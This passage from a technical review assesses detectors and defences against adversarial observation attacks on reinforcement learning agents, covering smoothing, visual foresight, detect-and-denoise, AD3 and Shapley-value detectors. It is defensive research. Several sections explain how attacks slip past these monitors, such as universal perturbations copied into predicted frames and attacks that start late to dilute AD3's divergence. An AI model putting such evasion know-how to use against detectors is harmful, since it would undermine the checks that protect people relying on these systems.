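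The 2.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the other results. Ahmed attributes it to a single gradient step with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20. But under PGD with the same budget and five random starts, normally a stronger attack, the undefended policy succeeded 72.5% of the time and the best method 82.5%. At a budget of 0.30, the figures were 42.5% and 75.8%. The defended policy is better in every comparison, but these gaps are much smaller than the one in the worst-case column.

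### The certificate belongs to the smoothed policy

The policy with the largest mean radius, 0.207, got only 57.5% of its robots to their goals. With the 500 noisy copies Ahmed used for each estimate, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.22, so the vote must have been almost unanimous at nearly every observation, even though the chosen action was often wrong. Ahmed attributes the errors to the policy having learned from another policy's episodes, which didn't cover some of the situations it later reached. Computing the radius term on the policy's own episodes avoids this.

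Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier's wrong answer can also have a large certified radius, and that the radius does not show whether the input has already been attacked.

Ahmed notes that the radii in the table apply only to a smoothed version of each policy, which chooses actions by a vote over noisy copies of the observation. They do not apply to the original policy, which controls the robots. That policy may choose "up" for one observation and "left" for an almost identical one. If few noisy copies fall in the region where it chooses "left", they barely affect the vote and the radius stays large, but an attacker can still move the observation into that region. Ahmed therefore uses the radius only to compare how smooth the trained policies are.

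Deploying the smoothed version would make the certificate valid, but smoothing at σ = 0.10 cut clean success to about 65%. The certificate would also be weak, because a radius of 0.141 covers a change of only 0.016 to each of the 75 numbers in an observation, while the PGD attacks with five random starts could change each by up to 0.20 or 0.30.

The drop to 65% happens even though the noise destroys almost no information. Every number in these observations is 0 or 1, and noise with σ = 0.10 pushes a number past the halfway point about three times in ten million. Rounding each number before it reaches the policy would remove practically all of the noise. It would also undo any attack that changes each number by less than 0.5, with no retraining or loss of clean success. Ahmed deliberately puts nothing between the sensor and the policy, but a designer with on-off observations should try rounding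 first. The study's methods matter more for sensors with continuous readings, which the experiments don't include.

The robots' policies had also trained without noise, because Ahmed collected the training episodes from clean observations. As with the agents that Sun and colleagues smoothed after training, the loss would probably have been smaller if the policies had trained with noise from the start.

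### Keeping the noise or dropping it

A designer can follow Wang and colleagues and keep both the noise and the proof, or follow Ahmed, drop both and rely on tests. The test results support dropping the noise for Ahmed's robots. In its worst test, the unsmoothed policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, more often than the smoothed policy did with no attack. Even if a new attack always defeated the unsmoothed policy, it would have to occur in about a third of all episodes before the smoothed policy did better on average, assuming the attack did not lower the smoothed policy's success rate.

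The same reasoning can favour keeping smoothing if it reduces clean reward by only a few per cent, as it did for plain PPO on the Humanoid robot. For an agent that earned 95% without noise and 92% with it, smoothing would break even if attacks occurred in about 3% of episodes, again assuming that the unsmoothed agent failed completely under attack and the smoothed one lost no reward.

The proof is worthwhile only if it covers the attacks the designer expects. It may well cover slight changes to a few readings from a four-number sensor, but it usually doesn't cover tampering with a whole camera image. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind generally don't cover changes such as rotating or shifting an image, and that an operator who trusts the word "guaranteed" may neglect other security measures. Their objection about wrong answers matters less for a certified reward, because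 an agent has to play well to earn one.

Relying on tests alone is more acceptable when attackers have little chance to experiment with the system, or when operators can retrain the policy after a new attack appears. It is harder to accept if attackers can study a copy of the policy for months, or if one successful attack would do permanent damage. In that last case, a certificate on the average reward is not enough either, and the designer needs a bound on the probability of such damage.

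Under the reward theorem, a useful guarantee needs a σ roughly as large as the attacker's episode budget. Before calculating any certificate, a designer can often find out whether the agent can still do its job with that much noise by training it at that σ and measuring its clean reward.

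## Visual foresight and detect-and-denoise: replacing a suspect observation

Smoothing alters every observation, even those nobody has tampered with. A detector can leave observations alone unless something looks wrong. The agent must still choose an action after an alarm, so some detectors also supply a substitute observation. Visual foresight, from 2017, predicts what the agent should be seeing, while detect-and-denoise, from 2022, tries to clean the observation that arrived. Neither method offers a certificate, so the evidence for both comes from tests.

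### How visual foresight works

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, use the fact that each frame of a game closely resembles the ones before it. A network that knows the last few frames and the agent's actions can usually predict the next frame. At each step, the defence does the following:

1. It gives the predictor the previous m frames and m actions, and gets back a predicted current frame.
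2. It runs the policy on both the received frame and the predicted one, which gives two action distributions.
3. It calculates the ℓ1 distance between them by adding up the differences in probability over all the actions.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise the agent acts on the received frame.

Suppose the policy gives "up", "down" and "stay" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on the received frame, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on the predicted one. The distance is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0, or 1.2, out of a possible 2. (A DQN agent outputs Q-values, which a program must first convert into probabilities.)

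The defence compares actions rather than pixels, so a blurry prediction does no harm as long as the policy would respond to it as it would to the real observation. An attack that doesn't change the policy's output raises no alarm, but none is needed because the agent takes the same action anyway.

The predictor learns from ordinary play, without any examples of attacks. Lin and colleagues recorded a million frames of each game while the agent made a random move 30% of the time. The random moves exposed the predictor to situations that a good player avoids. They trained the predictor to predict one frame ahead, then three, then five.

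### The original experiments

The tests used DQN agents on five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man). The attacks were FGSM and two slower methods that refine the perturbation over many steps, all with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.003. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is smaller than one grey level (1/255) and less than a third of the limit in Tekgul and Marchal's main attacks.

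Lin and colleagues tested detection by attacking a random half of the steps and counting only the attacks that changed the agent's action. On precision-recall curves, visual foresight did better than three detectors designed for single images in all five games. One of the three, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it), had nearly the same design as the predictor and the same amount of training data, so the advantage probably came from using past frames and actions. The curves do not show the false-alarm rate in normal play, and their precision applies only when half the steps are under attack.

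Agents with visual foresight kept earning good rewards when a large share of the steps were under attack. Agents that responded to an alarm with a random action did not, which shows that a good substitute matters. In the Freeway example on Lin and colleagues' code page, the agent scores 27 to 29 points without an attack, 0 under FGSM, and about its original score under FGSM with visual foresight.

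Lin and colleagues also tested versions of the Pong predictor saved at different stages of training, and the more accurate ones detected attacks better. They expect the method to suit games and controlled settings such as indoor robots, where the near future is fairly predictable. But if an enemy submarine suddenly appears at the edge of the screen in Seaquest, for example, the predicted frame may not contain it. The mismatch can then set off a false alarm, and the agent acts as if the submarine were not there.

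### The 2022 re-test

Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt visual foresight for their own DQN agents, using three past frames and an alarm threshold of 0.01, which they chose to get the best detection and recovery. They tested it against FGSM, which calculates a new change for every observation, and four attacks that reuse a fixed change. One of these, OSFW, calculates its change early in each episode. The other three (UAP-S, UAP-O and OSFW(U)) use universal perturbations, which the attacker prepares before the game and can add to any observation. The table gives average rewards over ten games with a per-step ℓ∞ budget of 0.01:

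| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight undid nearly all the damage from FGSM, even at a budget of 0.05. It did much worse against the fixed changes. In Pong, it made no difference under OSFW(U). It seems to do better in Freeway, but an agent can score 21 or 22 there with little skill. Even that protection disappeared under two of the attacks at larger budgets. At 0.05, the Freeway reward fell to 1.0 under OSFW and to 0 under OSFW(U), but it stayed above 23 under UAP-S and UAP-O.

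Without an attack, the defence did not reduce the reward in Pong, but it lowered the reward in Freeway from 34.0 to 32.0. False alarms must have caused that loss, because the agent acts on the received frame whenever there is no alarm. The difference between the games may come from their scoring. Freeway counts crossings within a fixed time, so every hesitation leaves less time to score, whereas a slightly wrong move in Pong is harmless unless the agent misses the ball.

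### Why altered past frames defeat the predictor

Visual foresight checks the current frame against a prediction made from earlier frames, which an attacker may also have altered. Lin and colleagues expected these earlier changes to do little harm, since they are meant to fool the policy, not the predictor. The FGSM results support this view. FGSM tailors each change to one observation, so any traces of old changes that survive in the prediction are unlikely to mislead the policy now.

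A universal perturbation repeatedly puts the same faint pattern into the agent's memory. Most of a video game frame does not move, so a good predictor copies much of the picture from recent frames and can easily copy the pattern as part of the background. The policy then makes the same mistake on the observed and predicted frames, so the two action distributions agree and the detector raises no alarm. Even if something else sets off the alarm, the predicted frame that replaces the observation still contains the attack.

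Tekgul and Marchal did not check whether the pattern appears in the predicted frames, so this explanation is likely but unproven. UAP-S and UAP-O produce weaker patterns than the other attacks at the same budget, which may be why the predictor removed part of their effect. But this does not explain why a larger budget made UAP-S less effective in Pong, where the defended agent's reward rose from 0.7 at a budget of 0.01 to 9.4 at 0.02.

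None of these attacks was designed to defeat visual foresight, but universal perturbations may accidentally make its predictor output a misleading frame. Lin and colleagues had considered an attacker who does this deliberately, but they knew of no predictor that anyone could manipulate in this way.

One possible remedy is to replace suspect frames in the agent's memory with the predicted ones, but each prediction would then build on earlier predictions, and the errors would accumulate. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes this problem in an agent that rejects surprising observations and relies on its world model, which gradually drifts from the true state until the agent accepts a real observation again. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) likewise found, in a version of Cartpole with extra sensors,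 that prediction-based recovery methods did worse during long attacks and attacks on several sensors.

Another remedy is to check the image against something the attacker can't alter. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compares a robot's camera images with readings from sensors in its body. This check doesn't rely on past images, but it works only if those sensors are trustworthy.

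### How detect-and-denoise works

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), Xiong, Eappen and colleagues use a detector and a denoiser and leave the policy unchanged. Both networks are autoencoders with a memory of earlier observations, which provides context for each new one.

Training takes place offline, using recordings:

1. The finished policy controls the robot with no attacker, and a program records the observations.
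2. The detector learns to reproduce these normal sequences.
3. The program applies two kinds of attack to the recorded observations, without running the robot.
4. The denoiser learns to turn the altered observations back into the originals. Its training data also includes unaltered observations, which it should leave as they are.

Most adversarial training attacks the agent while it is acting, which could make a real robot fall and break. Training on recorded data avoids that risk.

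The detector reconstructs each observation and raises an alarm if the ℓ∞ distance between the observation and its reconstruction, the largest difference in any single number, exceeds a threshold. It should reconstruct normal observations well and altered ones badly, because it was trained only on normal ones. If there is an alarm, the policy receives the denoiser's output for that step. Otherwise, it receives the original observation.

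An optional loss penalises the denoiser when an attack still changes the policy's action after denoising. Like the temporal-difference loss in S-DQN, it focuses training on errors that affect what the agent does. Unlike S-DQN, which denoises every observation, this defence normally denoises only those that set off the alarm.

### Rewards with and without the defence

Xiong and colleagues tested five simulated robots, each with a PPO policy and a policy trained using TD3, a successor to DDPG that always gives the same action for the same observation. The ℓ∞ budget was between 0.075 and 0.15 per step. There were four kinds of attack, two of which the denoiser had not seen in training. The table shows the reward under the most damaging of the four, along with the clean reward over 100 episodes and the share of normal steps that set off a false alarm:

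| Robot and policy | Clean reward, no defence | Clean reward, defended | False alarms | Worst attack, no defence | Worst attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 | 3,506 | 1% | 267 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,206 | 3,201 | 1% | 217 | 2,615 |
| Walker, TD3 | 4,719 | 4,712 | 1% | 187 | 4,005 |
| Walker, PPO | 4,007 | 3,980 | 5% | −38 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,790 | 8,935 | 5% | 1,017 | 8,174 |
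| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8,069 | 7,634 | 1% | 274 | 3,765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 | 5,804 | 1% | −893 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 | 5,538 | 1% | −351 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 | 5,438 | 1% | 420 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,568 | 4,429 | 1% | 396 | 1,695 |

On average, the defended agents kept about 97% of their clean reward. The defence also helped every agent under attack, some much more than others. Walker with TD3 kept 85% of its defended clean reward under the worst attack, while Ant with PPO kept only 19%. The Ant agent's detector missed almost no attacks, so the denoised observations must still have misled the policy.

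Xiong and colleagues also compared their agents with ATLA, which trains a policy against a learning attacker. Under the worst attack, five of their ten defended agents earned a higher reward than ATLA. But four of those five used TD3, which in most cases started with a much higher clean reward, while ATLA uses a form of PPO. Among the PPO agents, only the one for Hopper did better than ATLA. The comparison therefore shows that a designer can protect a good existing policy without retraining it, but not that denoising protects better than adversarial training.

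False alarms can become more common during an attack. For Hopper with TD3, the detector caught every step of one attack, but its published score implies that about 30% of its alarms were false, even though its false-alarm rate in normal play was only 1%. One likely reason is that the detector also uses earlier observations, so it can flag an untouched observation that follows several altered ones. The robot may also have been stumbling, which was rare in the detector's recordings of normal walking.

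### Attackers who know about the denoiser

In a further test, the attackers had full access to the detector and denoiser and designed their attacks around them. The defended agents' reward ranged from 28% lower to 63% higher than under the ordinary attacks. For Ant with TD3, reward was 14% to 28% lower under all four attacks.

Across the 40 combinations of agent and attack, the reward fell in 16 and rose in 23. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together, and to the randomness in both networks. But an informed attacker can still use the ordinary attack, so extra knowledge should never weaken the best available attack. The rises show that the search for a better attack often failed, and a more capable attacker might succeed. The losses of up to 28% are therefore a lower limit on the worst-case damage.

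### What later repair systems add

More recent systems also repair observations after an alarm. *TRACER* (2026), a defence for adaptive cruise control, monitors three variables and starts recovery when any of them leaves its normal range. A network trained on artificially disturbed driving records then reconstructs the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. *MDRC* (2026) repairs the observations of a traffic-light controller but leaves detection to a separate program, so its protection depends on how good that program is.

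Other systems repair observations with diffusion models, which generate or clean data by removing noise in many small steps. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) found that extra steps did not reduce the reward but made the agent slower. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP, a similar system, needs manual settings for each type and strength of noise. These repairs work well against small pixel changes, but *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that they fail when an attacker changes what the image shows.

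### What a false alarm costs

False alarms do much less harm when the system replaces the suspect observation than when it stops the robot. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and the alarms are independent. If the system stops the robot at the first alarm, the robot runs for about 100 steps on average and earns roughly a tenth of its normal reward in a 1,000-step episode. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, agents with this false-alarm rate kept at least 95% of their clean reward, because each false alarm only replaced one observation with a similar one.

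The loss of clean reward is roughly

clean loss ≈ f × H × c

where f is the share of steps with a false alarm, H the number of steps in the episode, and c the average reward lost per substitution, including any later effects. If the substitute were identical to the true observation, c would be zero and false alarms would cost nothing.

Two of the robots show how much c can vary. Walker with PPO and HalfCheetah with TD3 both had false alarms on 5% of steps, or about 50 in a 1,000-step episode. Walker lost 27 points of clean reward, about half a point per alarm, while HalfCheetah lost 855 points, or 17 per alarm. The denoiser's average error under attack was about a third larger for HalfCheetah, too small a difference to explain the whole gap. The loss per alarm also depends on how strongly the policy reacts to an error and how easily the robot recovers.

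A poor substitute can greatly reduce performance, as it did in Mohan and colleagues' driving task, where the detector reused the last observation it had accepted. On a motorway, an old observation soon gives the wrong positions for the other cars.

Visual foresight raises a false alarm only when the predicted frame gives a noticeably different action distribution from the observed one, so replacing the observation at those steps tends to affect what the agent does. Xiong and colleagues' detector uses only the observation, so many of its false alarms may hardly change the action. Visual foresight therefore needs either very few false alarms or a very accurate predictor.

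If a system can repair observations well enough, it may not need a detector. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) tested a robot policy on noisy and partly blocked camera images, and compared repairing every image with repairing only those that failed a quality check. Repair improved success after the noise began and made little difference to overall success when there was no noise. However, these were sensor faults, which are easier to repair than changes chosen to mislead the policy.

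A designer can measure how much substitution reduces reward by forcing the alarm on at every step with no attacker present. If the agent still earns nearly its full clean reward, the designer can set a low alarm threshold and catch more attacks. If the reward collapses, every false alarm is a risk, so the threshold has to be high enough to make false alarms rare.

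## AD3: a KL-divergence alarm on action sequences

The Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3), which Tekgul and Marchal developed in 2021 with Shelly Wang and N. Asokan, detects attacks using only a record of the agent's actions. Unlike visual foresight and detect-and-denoise, it does not need a neural network that can predict or rebuild what the agent should be seeing. A trained agent tends to choose its actions in a regular order. In Pong, for example, it may move the paddle one way for several steps before reversing. An attack that keeps changing the agent's actions disrupts that order, however it alters the image. AD3 does not alter observations or actions, so the agent plays as usual unless there is an alarm.

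The four researchers developed AD3 alongside their universal perturbations, the fixed patterns that visual foresight handled badly. The attacker calculates each pattern in advance from one recorded episode and a copy of the policy's network, so adding it during play takes only 0.027 milliseconds. Researchers have since applied the idea to physical objects. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball that makes a robot fail its task when the ball is in view of the robot's cameras.

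### KL divergence

AD3 compares the agent's current habits with its normal ones using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution, P, is from a reference distribution, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes i. The result, measured in nats, is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures*, part of an online course, explains KL divergence as "excess surprise", meaning how much more surprised people are, on average, if they expect outcomes to follow Q when they actually follow P. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it as a way to check whether the data a deployed system receives still resemble its training data.

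Suppose an agent normally repeats its last action 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time, but now repeats it only 60% of the time. The divergence of the present distribution from the normal one is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31 nats

In the other direction, with the present distribution as the reference, it is about 0.23 nats.

Tekgul and Marchal give no formula and mention the two distributions in both orders, so it is unclear which direction of the KL divergence AD3 uses. They also do not explain how AD3 handles pairs of actions that never occurred in one of the distributions. A pair that is missing from the reference distribution but present in the other makes the divergence infinite. If the reference is normal play, a single new pair in the current episode has this effect. If the reference is the current episode, the divergence is infinite early in almost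 every game, because the agent has not yet produced all its usual pairs.

A working program therefore has to give unseen pairs some small probability, and the divergence depends on how small. Suppose a pair that never occurred in training now makes up 5% of the agent's choices after a certain action. It adds 0.20 nats to the divergence for that action if the program gave it a probability of 0.001, and 0.43 nats if the program gave it 0.00001. AD3 also has a separate distribution for each previous action, so the program needs a way to combine their divergences into one number. Anyone rebuilding the detector from the paper alone would have to guess these details.

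### From action counts to an alarm

AD3 works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the agent plays 12 episodes in a safe environment. A program counts how often each action follows each other action and converts the counts into probabilities. If the agent moved up 1,000 times and moved up again 900 times, the probability of "up" after "up" is 0.9.
2. The agent plays another 24 clean episodes. At each step after the first t₁, the program calculates the divergence between the probabilities for the episode so far and those from the first 12 episodes. It sets the alarm threshold at a high percentile, p, of all these divergences.
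3. During use, the program counts the pairs of actions in the current episode. It makes no comparison for the first t₁ steps, because probabilities based on a few actions are unreliable.
4. After that, it updates the probabilities and recalculates the divergence at every step.
5. It raises an alarm if the divergence is above the threshold for at least a share r of the steps in a window of t₂ steps.

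The published description of the last step could also mean that the divergence must exceed the threshold by a certain percentage, but the values of r, from 0.6 to 1.0, make more sense as a share of the window.

In Pong, Tekgul and Marchal set t₁ to 400 steps, t₂ to 200, r to 0.9 and p to 100. With p at 100, the threshold is the highest divergence in any of the 24 clean games. A new clean game has a 1 in 25 chance of exceeding it, and to cause a false alarm it would also have to stay above it for 180 steps out of 200. The false-alarm rate should therefore be below 4% per game, provided that p stays at 100 and conditions do not change after the threshold is set.

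AD3 detects attacks only after a long delay. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, so the first check comes after 27 seconds and the earliest possible alarm after 580 steps, or 39 seconds. A point takes roughly 100 steps, so an attacker could win five or six points in that time.

### Results in three games

Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 in Pong, Freeway and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The agents were DQN, PPO and A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. Each agent faced the same five attacks as in the visual foresight re-test, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. These are the results from the final version of the paper, dated September 2022:

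| Game and agent | Steps before first check | Threshold percentile | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, all three agents | 400 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 400 | 95 | 1.0 | 0.8 for FGSM, otherwise 1.0 |
| Freeway, A2C | 400 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway, PPO | 200 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.5 for OSFW, 0.6 for OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, DQN | 60 | 97 | 0.2 for OSFW(U), otherwise 0.7 | 0.2 for OSFW(U), otherwise 1.0 |
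| Breakout, A2C | 60 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.8 for UAP-S, otherwise 1.0 |
| Breakout, PPO | 60 | 97 | 1.0 for FGSM, otherwise 0.8 | 1.0 |

Tekgul and Marchal claim in the abstract that AD3 detects "all known adversarial perturbations against DRL policies", which is more than the table supports. They are more cautious in their conference slides, where they describe AD3 as "not effective in Breakout", with a high false-alarm rate for the DQN and PPO agents.

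#### Missed attacks in Freeway

Tekgul and Marchal attribute low recall to some attacks changing too few of the agent's actions. In some Freeway episodes, OSFW(U) changed only 20% to 30% of the PPO agent's actions, which wasn't enough to noticeably alter its usual pattern of actions. The agent still earned a high reward in those games, so missing the attack did little harm.

That explanation is less reassuring for the DQN agent. AD3 missed FGSM in a fifth of that agent's attacked games, although the attack cut its average Freeway score from 34 points to 0. AD3 may have missed these attacks because it measures which action follows which, not how often the agent takes each action. If an attack freezes an agent that normally repeats its previous action 90% of the time, the repeat rate rises to 100%. That is a divergence of only 0.11 nats from normal play, about a third of the figure for the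 agent that switched too often, even though an agent that never moves in Freeway scores nothing. The paper does not include the action sequences needed to check this.

#### False alarms in Breakout

An agent under attack in Breakout can lose the game in as few as 112 steps, or about seven seconds. AD3 therefore has to start checking after 60 steps instead of 400. For the DQN agent, the earliest possible alarm comes at step 84, 28 steps before the shortest attacked game ends.

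Sixty actions are too few to estimate reliably how often the agent follows one action with another. Breakout has four actions, so AD3 must estimate three independent probabilities after each of them, or 12 in all. If each action depends only on the one before, the average divergence due to chance is roughly 12 divided by twice the number of steps, which is 0.10 nats after 60 steps and 0.015 after 400. A normal game therefore looks abnormal at first, and its divergence falls as more actions are recorded.

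Using the same threshold throughout the game makes this worse. Suppose a typical clean game lasts 1,500 steps. The divergence will exceed a 97th-percentile threshold on about 43 of them, mostly among the first steps that AD3 checks. For the DQN agent, 24 such steps in a window of 40 trigger an alarm, so an ordinary opening could cause a false one. Consistent with this, the A2C agent, with its threshold at the highest clean value, had no false alarms in Breakout, while the DQN and PPO agents, with thresholds at the 97th percentile, both had some.

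A designer could avoid much of the problem by comparing each step with the same step in the clean games, so that the threshold starts high and falls during the game. Tekgul and Marchal did not test this.

### How reliable the scores are

The scores come from ten episodes per setting, so a detector that catches all ten attacks could still have a true recall as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The result for Pong is much stronger, because AD3 had perfect scores in all 15 combinations of agent and attack.

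The precision figures are harder to interpret because Tekgul and Marchal do not report how many clean games they used. If there were ten clean games for every ten attacked ones, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall would mean about four false alarms in ten clean games. The DQN agent's precision and recall of 0.2 under OSFW(U) would mean that AD3 caught two attacks and raised eight false alarms. But clean games contain no attack, so their false-alarm rate should not depend on which attack is being tested. The PPO agent's false alarms also vary, from none in the FGSM test to two or three in each of the others. Most likely each test used different clean games, and ten were too few to measure the rate well.

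AD3's reported results are probably better than it would achieve in use, because of how Tekgul and Marchal chose its parameters. For each game and agent, they tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They do not describe a separate set of episodes for the final test. If a detector is tuned and tested on the same few episodes, its parameters can fit chance features of those episodes and raise its score. This is less of a concern for Pong, where one set of parameters worked for all three agents.

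The F1 score also puts little weight on false alarms if half the games in the test are under attack. With a precision of 0.7 and perfect recall, the detector gets an F1 score of 0.82 for the DQN agent in Breakout, despite a false-alarm rate of around 40%. An alarm that went off in every game would get 0.67. A designer who expects attacks to be rare should fix an acceptable false-alarm rate and then measure how many attacks the detector catches at that rate.

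Choosing parameters by F1 also requires examples of attacks, even though AD3 learns its normal probabilities from clean games only. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Detection on Reinforcement Learning-Based Interactive Recommender Systems* (2020), used such examples more directly, to train a neural network to tell attacked action sequences from normal ones in systems that recommend products or films. AD3 should depend less on the particular attacks used to develop it, but testing this fairly would require choosing the parameters with some attacks and measuring the results on others.

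### Attacks that start late

AD3 counts actions from the start of the episode, so a long stretch of normal play can hide an attack that begins later. The agent in the earlier example normally repeats its actions 90% of the time. If it plays normally for 1,500 steps and an attack then reduces that figure to 60% for the next 300, it has repeated its actions 85% of the time over the whole episode. The divergence is then only 0.012 nats, compared with 0.31 if the attack had begun at the first step.

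Tekgul and Marchal designed AD3 for attacks that continue throughout the episode. They say an attacker could avoid detection by attacking less often, but that this would make the attack less effective. In many tasks it might not, since a few well-timed changes can do as much damage as constant interference.

Counting only recent actions would prevent old ones from hiding new ones. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested this on language-model agents that fix software, to spot failures rather than attacks. It measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a failed run gets a higher alarm score than a successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the window grew from the last two transitions to the last ten, AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.83 on one dataset, but only from 0.54 to 0.59 on another. A short window can therefore carry useful information, but not for every kind of agent. In AD3,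 it would also bring back the problem from Breakout, because probabilities estimated from few actions vary more by chance.

No independent group appears to have published a re-test of AD3. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) compared more than a dozen methods for detecting changes in an agent's environment, but not AD3. Its results suggest that slow changes are difficult for detectors in general. On LunarLander, the best score was 0.96 when the usual correlations broke down, but 0.73 for a gradual drift.

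AD3 is also limited to agents that choose from a list of actions. A robot that sets the force at each joint almost never repeats exactly the same action, so counting pairs of actions isn't useful unless the designer groups similar forces together. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) describes a detector for teams of agents with continuous actions. The detector replaces the table of counts with neural networks that learn how the agents normally behave, and each agent runs it using only its own observations.

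### Stopping the episode after an alarm

AD3 cannot supply a substitute observation, so Tekgul and Marchal suggest that the agent suspend the episode, at least in tasks that can end in a clear loss. They tested this with the DQN agent in Pong, counting a game as lost only if the computer reached 21 points first and AD3 had not raised an alarm. The table gives the number of games lost out of ten with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. SA-MDP is the training method from the CROP experiments that makes the policy less sensitive to small changes.

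| Defence | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Visual foresight | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| SA-MDP | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AD3 with suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row counts a suspended game as zero losses, the same as a win, so it does not show that AD3 helped the agent win. Under FGSM, the agent with visual foresight won its games 21 to 0, while the agent with AD3 stopped playing, probably when it was several points behind. The measure also does not penalise false alarms, because suspending a clean game that the agent was about to win is not a loss either. A timer that stopped every game after 580 steps would do just as well in this table, as long as no game had finished by then.

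Tekgul and Marchal present the experiment as an example of combining detection with a method that restores the agent's reward, but the table reports results for each defence tested separately. In a combined system, the agent could continue with repaired observations and stop only if its actions still looked abnormal. If the repair worked, the actions would look normal and AD3 would correctly raise no alarm.

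Suspending a game of Pong is harmless, but a moving car cannot just stop acting. It would have to brake, pull over, or hand control to a person or a backup system. The policy could not safely carry out that manoeuvre, because it would still be acting on altered observations. A backup system would need sensors that the attacker had not reached, and it would have to be ready at all times. A false alarm would also be dangerous if it made the car stop in a lane of fast traffic. An attacker who only wanted to stop the car could do so by setting off the alarm.

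The delay is an even more basic obstacle. With the Pong settings and 15 decisions a second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover 800 metres before the first check and nearly 1.2 kilometres before the earliest possible alarm. A car that steers the wrong way can crash within a second or two, so in this respect driving is more like Breakout than Pong. Checking sooner would mean judging the policy on a few dozen actions, as in Breakout, where this produced false alarms. AD3 is better suited to attacks that do damage slowly, in systems that can safely pause while someone investigates.

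## Shapley-value detectors on a simulated drone

AD3 needs a long run of actions to raise an alarm, and it works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) tried to detect attacks within a few steps on a drone that steers with continuous commands. Their detectors monitor which inputs most influence each decision. Hickling et al. expect an attack to alter this pattern of influence even when it changes the image too little for a person to notice.

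### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For a policy, they give each input a share of the difference between the policy's output for a given observation and its average output.

Suppose a drone's turn rate depends on a depth image and on the bearing to its goal. A program can estimate what the policy would do without one of these inputs by filling it in with values from ordinary flights and averaging the results:

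| What the policy knows | Turn rate to the right (degrees per second) |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0 |
| The image only | 20 |
| The bearing only | 10 |
| Both | 24 |

The image adds 20 to the turn rate if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the bearing. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, or 17. The bearing adds 10 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7. The two Shapley values add up to the full turn rate of 24.

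With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the policy's average output when only those inputs are given.

If an attacker then alters the image slightly, the policy might turn left at 12 degrees per second given only the image, and left at 6 given both inputs. The bearing's Shapley value only changes from 7 to 8, but the image's changes from 17 to −14. Shapley values always add up to the output minus its average, so an attack that changes the action has to change at least one of them. A real obstacle on the right would change them too, so the detector has to learn to distinguish patterns caused by real scenes from those caused by tampering.

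### DeepSHAP, a fast approximation

The number of sets doubles with each extra input, reaching 281 trillion with 48 inputs, so an exact calculation soon becomes impossible. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) identify the amount of computation as the main obstacle to using Shapley values in practice.

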